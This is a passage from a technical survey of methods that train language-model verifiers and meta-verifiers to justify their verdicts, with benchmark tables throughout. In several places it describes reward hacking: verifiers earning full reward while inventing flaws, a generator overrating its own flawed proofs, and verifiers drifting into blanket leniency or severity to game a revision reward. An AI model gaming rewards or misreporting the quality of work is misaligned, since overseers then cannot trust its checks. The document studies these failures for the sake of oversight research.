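Li and colleagues object that a single predicted number doesn't show what an explanation got wrong. In their method, EnGRICH, one model reads the request and both responses and writes a checklist of one to five points that a good explanation should cover. Another model marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. With m points covered, u missing and e misstated, the score is

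2m / (2m + u + 2e).

An explanation that covers two of four points and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates one of the other two instead of omitting it, it scores 4/7, or 0.57, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it.

The checklist writer first learns from checklists based on human comments, which cover 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. During RL it also trains on the other 48,000, which have only verdict labels. On these, a checklist earns more reward when explanations with correct verdicts score higher on it than explanations with wrong ones.

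This brings back part of the original problem, because points that predict the label can earn a reward even if they aren't the real reasons for the preference. To limit this, Li and colleagues keep training the checklist writer on the pairs with human comments. They acknowledge that the scores don't guarantee agreement with people on unfamiliar data or rule out reward hacking.

Extending the reward to the 48,000 pairs improved both explanations and verdicts. Compared with giving those pairs only a verdict reward, the full method reduced the share of correct verdicts with unreliable explanations from 22.1% to 17.1% for a verifier based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It also raised average verdict accuracy on seven benchmarks from 67.4% to 70.3%. Without the extension, accuracy was no better than with verdict-only training on all pairs.

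### Do the explanations improve?

Lai and colleagues compared R-Align with verdict-only training on the same data. The table gives percentages, with the result for verdict-only training first and R-Align second.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right in both respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 47.8 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 | 66.1 → 70.3 |
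| 8B, PPE-Preference | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 | 33.5 → 41.4 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 | 40.1 → 54.0 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 | 62.5 → 78.5 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 | 35.6 → 48.1 |

Spurious correctness fell in every case. For the 14-billion-parameter verifier on HelpSteer3, it fell to 29.2%, also below the 40.0% measured before any training. R-Align therefore prevented the decline that verdict-only training causes and improved the verifier beyond its starting point.

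However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing. If Gemini tends to miss certain faults, R-Align trains the verifier to miss them too, and the test can't detect this. Some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to give the reasons Gemini would give.

RationaleRM's references come from human comments, so its results don't have this weakness. Its reward raised agreement with the human reasons to 0.3718 on HelpSteer3. On creative writing, a new type of task, the reward prevented the decline, but the gain was much smaller, from 0.2385 before training to 0.2526. On HelpSteer3, the verifier may have partly learned which kinds of problem those annotators usually mention.

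One-sided praise, which verdict-only training had made common, fell to 0.05% of reasons. This is partly because the references from Wang and colleagues list only problems, so a reason that praised one response was unlikely to earn a reward.

### Do the verdicts improve?

A reward for explanations can also improve verdicts. It gives less credit to lucky guesses, and it provides a training signal when all the verdicts in a group are correct but the explanations differ in quality. The table compares average accuracy after verdict-only training and training with an explanation reward. The benchmarks differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

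| Method and starting model | Verdict-only | With explanation reward |
|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-14B | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| RationaleRM, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-8B | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| R-Align, Qwen3-14B | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| RM-NLHF, 7B Qwen | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| EnGRICH, Gemma 3 12B | 67.4 | 70.3 |

(The figure of 63.4% for RM-NLHF is the average of the seven benchmark scores in the paper, which itself prints an average of 64.8%.)

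RationaleRM has the largest accuracy gains. Most of its 14-billion-parameter model's improvement came from JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether verifiers notice small errors despite differences in style, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7%. R-Align changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in five of its six comparisons, even though it greatly improved the explanations.

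Li and colleagues retrained their two starting models with the rewards from RationaleRM and RM-NLHF but failed to reproduce those methods' gains. Average accuracies were 65.9% and 66.6% with RationaleRM's reward, and 66.3% and 67.2% with RM-NLHF's. Verdict-only training reached 65.9% and 67.4%, so neither method had a clear advantage over it.

The comparison puts RationaleRM at a disadvantage because it needs human comments and so trained on only 12,000 pairs, while verdict-only training used all 60,000. It still came within a point of verdict-only training, which is respectable with a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF could use all the pairs, so its lack of a gain is stronger evidence. But Li and colleagues trained small added sets of weights instead of the whole models, and they were comparing the earlier methods with their own.

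EnGRICH's gain comes only partly from its explanation score, because the method also has the verifier revise a judgment when every verdict in a group is wrong. Without the explanation score, the Gemma verifier's average fell from 70.3% to 68.2%. The score therefore seems to add about two percentage points, similar to the gain RM-NLHF's developers reported.

### Valid reasons that the reference leaves out

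A reference explanation can omit a valid reason, as in an example from Wang and colleagues. A user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Response A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5, the verifier, wrote that the response ignores Douglas Hurd, who was also a minister under Thatcher. One annotator had pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that prepared the reference removed the remark as extraneous.

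GPT-5's other three reasons matched all three human points, but the objection about Hurd was second on its list. Under average precision, its score would be (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81. Without the objection, the score would be 1. A verifier trained with this reward would learn to drop sensible points that the human explanation lacks, or move them to the end of its list.

The other methods treat extra reasons differently. RM-NLHF's overlap score falls with every core argument that has no match. R-Align's meta-verifier can pass an explanation with extra reasons if it also names the deciding factors. EnGRICH's score ignores anything not on the checklist, so extra reasons don't lower it, whether they are valid or false. None of these methods rewards a verifier whose only reason is good but missing from the reference.

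Better references would reduce this problem, but they take a lot of work to produce. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators who explain their choices also label more carefully, so the only extra work is organising the reasons into a list. Even so, three annotators reviewed each of 350 creative-writing pairs, and only 207 pairs remained after the researchers removed those with disagreements. RM-NLHF's developers also warn that HelpSteer3's comments may not transfer to data that reflects different regional or cultural preferences.

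Comparing explanations during training also takes time. In RM-NLHF, it lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter verifier and from 655 to 766 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter one. These figures apply when the scoring model runs while the verifier is still writing other judgments. If scoring starts only after the verifier has finished, a step for the smaller verifier takes 289 seconds.

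## Can an explanation be scored without a reference?

A scorer can compare an explanation with the work it describes instead of with a reference. If a verifier reports that step 4 of a proof divides by zero, another model can check whether it does. A valid reason then counts even if no annotator thought of it. However, the scorer needs more skill, because it has to judge the work itself. In RM-NLHF's test, gpt-5-mini did much worse at this than at comparing explanations with human comments.

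### Full reward for invented flaws

Shao and colleagues built such a scorer for DeepSeekMath-V2, a theorem-proving model from November 2025. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier started from a model already trained with SFT on mathematical and coding tasks. They then used RL to train it to summarise a proof's flaws and grade the proof, with a reward based on how close its grade was to the expert's.

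Like other verdict-only rewards, this one does not score the explanation, so the verifier could earn full reward while inventing flaws. A generator that relies on the explanation will then rewrite steps that were correct.

More recent models also reject proofs for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. It rejected 55.1% of all the invalid proofs for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with an incorrect or incomplete explanation.

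### Training a meta-verifier

To fix this, Shao and colleagues asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. They used these ratings to train a meta-verifier with RL. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, looks for mistakes in the analysis and then rates it by these rules:

| Analysis | Rating |
|---|---|
| All the reported flaws are wrong | 0 |
| Some of the reported flaws are wrong | 0.5 |
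| The reported flaws are real, but the grade doesn't fit them or the wording is inaccurate | 0.5 |
| The reported flaws are real and the grade fits | 1 |
| No flaws reported, and the grade fits | 1 |

The last rule applies even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that an analysis reports and doesn't look for ones the analysis missed.

Shao and colleagues then trained the verifier further, with this rating as an extra factor in its reward. The two parts of the reward cover different mistakes. If the verifier overlooks every flaw in a worthless proof and gives it a 1, the meta-verifier's rating doesn't lower the reward, but the wrong grade reduces it to zero. If the verifier gives the right grade for an invented reason, the rating removes the reward.

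An incomplete list of flaws can still earn full reward. If a proof has two fatal errors, the verifier only has to name one to justify a score of 0, which is enough to reject the proof but not to repair it. To address this, *ScalePRM* (2025) prompts a second model to check whether the first one missed errors, as well as whether it marked correct steps as wrong. This makes the second model's job harder, because it has to search the solution again.

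After training with the meta-verifier, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the training reward. Training against a scorer tends to raise that scorer's ratings even where experts would disagree with them. R-Align avoided this problem by using one model for training and another for testing. Expert ratings from before and after training would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

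Kong and colleagues found that rewarding the analysis can also improve the verdict. They trained two verifiers with GRPO, one with a reward for the verdict alone and one with a reward that also covered the analysis. On 94 held-out proofs, the verdict-only verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones and the other rejected 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than that of DeepSeek's, though, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's.

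### Labelling proofs automatically

As a generator improves, its errors become subtler and experts take longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several separate analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports flaws several times. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of these assessments support it.
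3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are confirmed, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, experts grade the proof or the developers discard it.

This procedure replaced expert grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give an agreement rate.

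The procedure uses the lowest confirmed grade because most analyses of a flawed proof may miss the flaw. Suppose each analysis finds the flaw with probability 0.3. At least one of eight independent analyses would then find it with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, but a majority vote among the eight would reject the proof only about 6% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that on olympiad-level proofs, rejecting a proof whenever any check found an error worked better the more checks they ran, but majority voting barely helped.

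More analyses also produce more false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that extra checks can only add reported errors, so they tend to catch more flawed proofs but also reject more sound ones. If each analysis of a correct proof has an independent 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight analyses will report one.

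The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms. Suppose it wrongly supports an invented flaw in 20% of its assessments. A majority of five assessments then supports the flaw about 6% of the time. If one confirmed analysis is enough for a low grade, the chance that a correct proof gets one falls from 57% to about 5%.

Weaker verifiers need this check more. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that their dataset labelled correct but a model had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the labels had missed, nine identified a minor one and two were nonsense. Of 20 by the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense.

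### When analyses miss the same flaws

The figure of 0.94 is right only if the analyses are independent, but analyses by the same model are likely to miss the same errors. Suppose that in half of all flawed proofs each analysis finds the flaw with probability 0.6, and in the other half no analysis ever finds it. The average probability is still 0.3, but at least one of eight analyses finds the flaw in only about 50% of the proofs, and running eighty wouldn't raise that above 50%.

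Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In the example, ρ is 0.43, so eight analyses are equivalent to two independent ones. Two independent analyses would find the flaw 51% of the time, close to the actual 50%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a similar correlation among real models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different set of ten judges was worth 3.51 independent ones. Errors may be even more correlated across repeated analyses by one model,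 which share the same training.

Kohli's result may not carry over to proofs, because people often disagree about how two sentences relate. But Kong and colleagues' verifier shows the same pattern on proofs. Before they added repeated checking, it rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. When it made eight passes and rejected a proof if any pass found it invalid, it rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones. If the eight passes had been independent, it would have rejected practically all invalid proofs and accepted only about 19% of valid ones. The later passes therefore mostly repeated the first one's verdict.

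Agreement between different models isn't a reliable label either. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five judgments of each proof from three models and kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They then had people check samples from 30 groups of these proofs, each from one combination of problem source, prompting method and generator. They discarded 12 groups because the unanimous labels matched the human judgments too rarely. In the 18 groups they kept, the labels matched 94.3% of the time on average.

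Shared blind spots can persist when a verifier labels its own training data. If it never detects a certain kind of error, proofs with that error get a 1, and the next version learns to accept them. The meta-verifier can't prevent this because it only checks reported flaws. To find such errors, developers could ask experts to grade a random sample of the proofs labelled 1.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

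Shao and colleagues also used the verifier to train a generator. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws in it. They therefore rewarded the generator for both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The verifier grades the proof. The self-assessment scores well if its grade is close to the verifier's and the flaws it reports are real. The table shows the total reward when the generator reports no false flaws and its own grade fits the flaws it reports.

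| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a failure than for leaving it out, and a much higher one for fixing the proof. "Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so the generator gets no credit for reporting a flaw that the verifier does not detect.

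The finished model could write proofs, assess them and revise them. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. AI has since gone far beyond these November 2025 results, moving from contest problems to open research questions.

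The contest results also test the verifier's verdicts independently, because experts graded the final proofs. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the model typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. However, the three contests had only 24 problems, and passing all 64 analyses is a stricter test than a verifier usually applies.

### Scoring the claims in an explanation

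Explaining why one chat response is better than another requires weighing several qualities, whereas a flaw in a proof is fairly objective. Sun and colleagues address this with DECERT (Decision-Certificate Supervision), published in October 2026. The verifier compares two responses on criteria such as correctness and clarity, cites evidence from both, names a winner for each criterion, and then gives an overall verdict. DECERT splits this explanation into claims, records which claims depend on which, and calculates three scores from 0 to 1.

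**Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from each other. A model checks each claim against the responses and the claims it depends on. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise, and each criterion gets the score of its weakest claim. DECERT combines these scores using set weights. For programming and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

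**Coverage** measures whether the explanation addresses the important issues. GPT-4o-mini first reads the request and both responses, but not the explanation, and lists up to six issues, each weighted from 1 to 3 by importance. Suppose it lists three issues with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the explanation makes sound claims that fully cover the first and half cover the second. Its coverage is (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67. Claims and issues are matched one to one, as in RationaleRM.

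**Decision support** measures whether the established claims are enough to justify the verdict. Suppose they show that A is better on correctness and following instructions and that the two responses tie on completeness, but none of them covers clarity. DECERT assumes that the missing criterion favours B as strongly as possible. The support for A is then 0.40 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.15 = 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

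The overall quality of the explanation is the geometric mean of the three scores:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3).

If any of the three scores is zero, the result is zero, whereas an ordinary average of 1, 1 and 0 would be 0.67.

The two judgments about light's travel time both correctly favoured Response A. The one that identified the conversion error scored 0.944 for soundness, 1 for coverage and 1 for decision support, giving a quality of 0.98. The one that called B's five minutes correct scored 0.232, 0.5 and 1 on the same measures, giving a quality of 0.49. Both explanations support choosing A, so they score equally for decision support, and the difference in quality comes from soundness and coverage.

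### Testing the scores with planted flaws

Sun and colleagues tested the scores by editing 2,000 judgments. They replaced real evidence with invented details, removed the parts that supported the verdict, or reversed the verdict without changing the explanation. The table shows the percentage of edits that lowered each score by more than 0.05.

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Quality |
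|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Missing key issues | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Reversed verdict | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Each score mainly catches the kind of flaw it was designed for, which supports using all three. Quality also fell after 16.5% of edits that added a true advantage of the losing response and 20.5% of edits that added true but irrelevant details. A verifier trained on these scores may therefore learn to leave out the losing response's strengths, even though readers benefit from hearing about them.

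Missing issues were the hardest flaw to detect, probably in part because the lists of issues were poor. On 500 human-annotated examples, GPT-4o-mini listed only 29% of the issues that people had noted, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached 30% and 42%. A verifier that spots a problem missing from the list gets no credit for coverage.

DECERT therefore still relies partly on references. Its list of issues is much like EnGRICH's checklist and can also omit valid reasons. But the model that writes the list doesn't see which verdict is labelled correct, so it doesn't have to justify a mistaken label, whereas Gemini sometimes did when it wrote references for R-Align. Soundness and decision support don't depend on the list.

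### Ranking judgments that share a verdict

For each training case, Sun and colleagues sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B and gave each a total score:

total = (correct + 0.5 × quality) / 1.5,

where "correct" is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict with a worthless explanation scores 0.67, and a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation scores 0.33. A good explanation therefore can't lift a wrong verdict above a correct one.

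If the eight judgments included both correct and wrong verdicts, the researchers paired the highest-scoring judgment with the lowest-scoring one for DPO. They also used the highest-scoring judgments as SFT examples. If all eight verdicts were correct, they paired the best and worst explanations only when the two differed in quality by more than 0.25. They discarded cases where every verdict was wrong. This gave them about 10,000 SFT examples and 8,000 DPO pairs, of which about 3,000 contrasted explanations for the same correct verdict.

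They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with SFT and then DPO. The table compares DECERT with verdict-only training on the same source data.

| Model and benchmark | Verdict-only | DECERT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench accuracy | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench accuracy | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench, right in both orders | 39.1 | 42.6 |

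The gains of about three points are consistent across the models and benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since verdict-only training can't form pairs from cases where every verdict is correct. Pairing explanations at random in those cases would show how much the quality scores contribute.

The choice of average made a surprisingly large difference. Without the same-verdict pairs, the Llama verifier was right in both orders for 46.7% of RM-Bench pairs, compared with 52.9% when they were included. When the researchers used an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, the figure was only 43.0%. Yet the two averages had worked almost equally well for detecting planted flaws, differing by two to five points. The method may be sensitive to small changes in scoring, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

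DECERT also made verdicts less dependent on the order of the responses, although training never presented the same pair in both orders. On HelpSteer3, the untrained Llama verifier chose the same response in both orders for 61.2% of pairs, and training raised this to 74.2%. For Qwen, the share rose from 67.9% to 81.4%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0% for Llama and from 53.6% to 62.9% for Qwen. These figures imply that average accuracy over the two orders rose by about eight points for Llama but only about 2.5 for Qwen, so Qwen mainly became more consistent. A plausible reason for the greater consistency is that a verifier that has to cite specific evidence from both responses is less able to favour the one it reads first.

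The explanations also improved. The share of reasons with conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and the share that made general claims of correctness with no concrete evidence fell from 35.0% to 25.1%. The verifiers updated their explanations more often when the researchers edited the evidence in a response.

### Filtering out malformed explanations

A much simpler approach is to check only whether the explanation is readable. In ProofVerifier, the reward depends on whether a yes-or-no verdict about a proof is correct. Yang and colleagues noticed that their verifier sometimes repeated phrases, interrupted itself or jumped to a verdict with little justification. These outputs were still sometimes right, so RL reinforced them. In the failed runs they inspected, the verifier's writing often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps of these problems appearing.

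They added a fluency judge, a model that looks for such defects without checking the mathematics. Any output it flags gets no reward. In one stretch of training it flagged 0.6–2.0% of outputs, and a manual check suggested that about 96% of its decisions were right. The filter keeps explanations readable, but it doesn't reject a fluent explanation that describes a nonexistent flaw.

Yang and colleagues also found that explanation length depends on how training weights the tokens. Their verifier accepted proofs in a few words but needed more space to locate an error. Suppose one output has 100 tokens and another has 900. Standard GRPO gives both outputs the same total weight, so each token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. In their runs, this led to nearly empty explanations. Weighting every token equally gives the long output 90% of the total, and in their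 runs this led to long, repetitive explanations. They used a mixture of 60% of the first scheme and 40% of the second, which gives the long output 66% of the weight in this example.

With both changes, verdict accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 71.6% to 76.8% at 8 billion parameters and from 72.5% to 82.4% at 32 billion. Verdict accuracy doesn't show whether the explanations became more accurate.

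### What checks the checker?

A meta-verifier can also make mistakes, and a third model that checked it would need checking too. DeepSeekMath-V2 stops at the meta-verifier and relies on the expert ratings used to train it. Meta-verification is only worthwhile if judging an analysis is easier than judging the proof itself.

Confirming a reported flaw is probably easier than finding one. To find an error in a 40-step proof, a reader may have to examine every step, but to confirm a reported error, the reader can often check only the step in question. Shao and colleagues give this as a reason for their design and add that models need fewer examples to learn the task. Confirming is no easier when an analysis reports no flaws, because the reader has to examine the whole proof. Their rule is to pass such analyses, which keeps the meta-verifier's task easy but means that it doesn't check for missed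 flaws. Some reported flaws are also hard to confirm. For example, to check the claim that a proof overlooks a case, the reader has to work out which cases exist.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a related idea on people. Participants answered exam questions, judged pairs of other people's answers, or judged pairs of those judgments. Across these three levels, accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then to 90.6%, but people at each level could build on all the earlier work. Compared with a majority vote among judgments that took about the same total effort, the last level was zero to four points more accurate across five subjects, a difference of at most three of the 64 questions in each subject.

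The models in their experiments mostly failed to benefit. When Qwen2.5-14B judged two wrong answers, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. When one of the two was right, it did so 55.5% of the time. These were small, older models with no training in judging critiques, and they had to answer the question instead of checking a particular flaw. The results suggest that a meta-verifier needs training for the job and may accept a mistake that appears in everything it reads, but they don't rule out a good one.

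Expert analyses make checking a model's explanation much more reliable. When Kong and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b an expert's analysis of each proof, its ratings of other models' analyses agreed with the experts' ratings 96.7% of the time. When it judged proofs on its own, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Developers could use a modest number of expert analyses to test a meta-verifier that normally works without them, preferably on proofs from newer generators than those that produced its training data.

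Formal proof checkers such as Lean mechanically verify proofs written in a formal language, without relying on a language model's judgment. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to ground the training of verifiers for proofs in ordinary language. A person or model still has to translate the ordinary proof into Lean's language, and a faulty translation can make a wrong step look right or a right one look wrong. No such tool exists for many other tasks, such as deciding which of two replies would better comfort someone who froze during a presentation.

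## Can an explanation be rewarded for helping to fix the work?

Another way to reward an explanation is to test whether it helps fix the work. The verifier explains what is wrong, a generator uses that explanation to revise the work, and a program checks the revision against tests or an answer key. The verifier earns a reward if the revision passes. Nobody has to grade the explanation or write a reference explanation.

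This reward also favours complete explanations. Naming one of a proof's two fatal errors could earn full reward in DeepSeekMath-V2, but a revision usually fails unless the generator repairs both.

### An early version for code

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) applied the idea to programming with an early method called CTRL. The verifier reads a problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The verifier and the generator both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the verifier was trained.

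Before training, the model's explanations raised the share of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, only from 7.88% to 8.36%. To get better examples for supervised fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues ran each program on its tests and gave the model a hint based on the result. If the program failed some tests, the hint included the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it failed them all, the hint was to start again. They then removed the hints from the training examples and discarded explanations that mentioned them, so that the verifier would learn to write similar explanations from the program alone.

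The RL stage used GRPO with a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The table gives percentages of all CodeContests problems.

| Source of the explanations | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | | |
| Untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| CTRL after SFT | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL after RL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
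| CTRL after RL, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| CTRL after RL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After SFT, the generator fixed more programs but also broke more, so the total number of correct programs didn't change. RL improved both figures, and the resulting pass rate of 11.76% equals what the untrained model achieved when it could see the test results while writing its explanations. Five rounds of explanation and revision with the RL-trained model doubled the original pass rate, while five rounds with the untrained model reached only 9.21%.

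The verifier could also help a stronger generator. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the share of problems solved rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round of revision and 25.45% after five. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, CTRL raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 33.39% in one round, but the untrained model's explanations raised it to 35.36%.

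RL barely improved CTRL's verdicts beyond what SFT achieved. SFT raised the F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2% to 68.6%, and RL raised it to 69.1%.

### Why verifiers became too lenient or too severe

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined this weakness using grade-school mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter verifier. They tried three rewards that depended only on the generator's answers:

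- The revision reward was 1 if the revised answer was correct and 0 otherwise.
- The change reward was the same, minus 1 if the original answer was already correct.
- The correction reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer correct, and 0 otherwise.

With the revision and change rewards, the verifier became too lenient. The generator kept more of its correct answers but fixed few of its wrong ones. With the correction reward, the verifier became too severe, so the generator fixed more wrong answers but also spoiled more correct ones. Each reward improved verdicts on one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and made them worse on the other.

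A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. When the verifier criticises an answer, the generator spoils a fifth of the correct ones and fixes a fifth of the wrong ones. When the verifier accepts an answer, the generator leaves it alone. The total rewards are then:

| Verifier's behaviour | Revision reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | 12 |
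| Criticises everything | 56 | 17.6 |
| Criticises only wrong answers | 68 | 20 |

Accurate verdicts score highest under both the revision reward and the correction reward. But a verifier that can't yet tell correct work from incorrect work scores higher under the revision reward if it accepts everything, and under the correction reward if it criticises everything. Every total under the change reward is 60 lower than in the revision column, so the change reward favours the same behaviour as the revision reward.

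### Verdict accuracy first, then helpfulness

Xi and colleagues therefore split RL into two stages. In the first, the verifier earns a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it earns the revision reward plus a smaller, weighted reward for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. (The weight is 0.2 in the paper's main text and 0.9 in its appendix.)

The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. "Answers" is the percentage correct after revision. The CTRL row gives results for a verifier that Xi and colleagues trained on the same tasks with CTRL's method.

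| Verifier | MATH answers | MATH verdicts | GSM8K answers | GSM8K verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | | 75.7 | |
| SFT | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

They also removed parts of the method from a 3-billion-parameter version and tested it on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Training | MATH answers | MATH verdicts | AQuA answers | AQuA verdicts |
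|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| First stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both stages, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |

Verdicts worsened most when the second stage included nothing to preserve their accuracy. The evidence for a separate first stage is weaker. Starting directly with the combined reward lowered scores by one point on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA, or seven of AQuA's 254 questions. Each stage ran for 500 steps, so leaving one out may also have meant less training.

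Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had used a similar order a few months earlier in *RefCritic*, partly because training on verdicts alone avoids the compute needed to generate revisions. They ran 600 steps with a verdict reward and then 300 with a revision reward added. The revision reward was the share of eight revisions that reached the correct answer, and it applied only when the verifier had correctly rejected a wrong solution.

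In a control run, the last 300 steps continued with the verdict reward alone. The generator in this run solved 19.6% of the 2025 AIME problems after revision, compared with 21.2% when the revision reward was added. The differences on two other sets of competition problems were 1.3 and 2.1 points. With a stronger starting model, adding the second stage raised the 2025 AIME score from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the other two scores.

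### Staged training on web pages

In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (October 2026), Meng, Zhang and colleagues compared staging with several alternatives. They trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write an interactive web page, judge it and revise it. As the verifier, the model reads the page's code and a list of requirements, decides whether the page meets each one, and suggests a fix for each failure. It never sees the page run, but during training a browser operates the page and checks the requirements.

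The verdict reward is

share of failures caught + share of working features accepted − 1.

A verifier that calls everything broken gets a verdict reward of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that accepts everything. The helpfulness reward is the average browser score of three revisions minus the draft's score. Meng and colleagues used only the verdict reward for the first 15 updates, then the helpfulness reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward.

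The table shows scores on two benchmarks of working web pages, before and after revision. The last row is for a model trained to revise its pages without any explanation.

| Reward for the verifier | WebRise draft | WebRise revised | WebGen-Bench draft | WebGen-Bench revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
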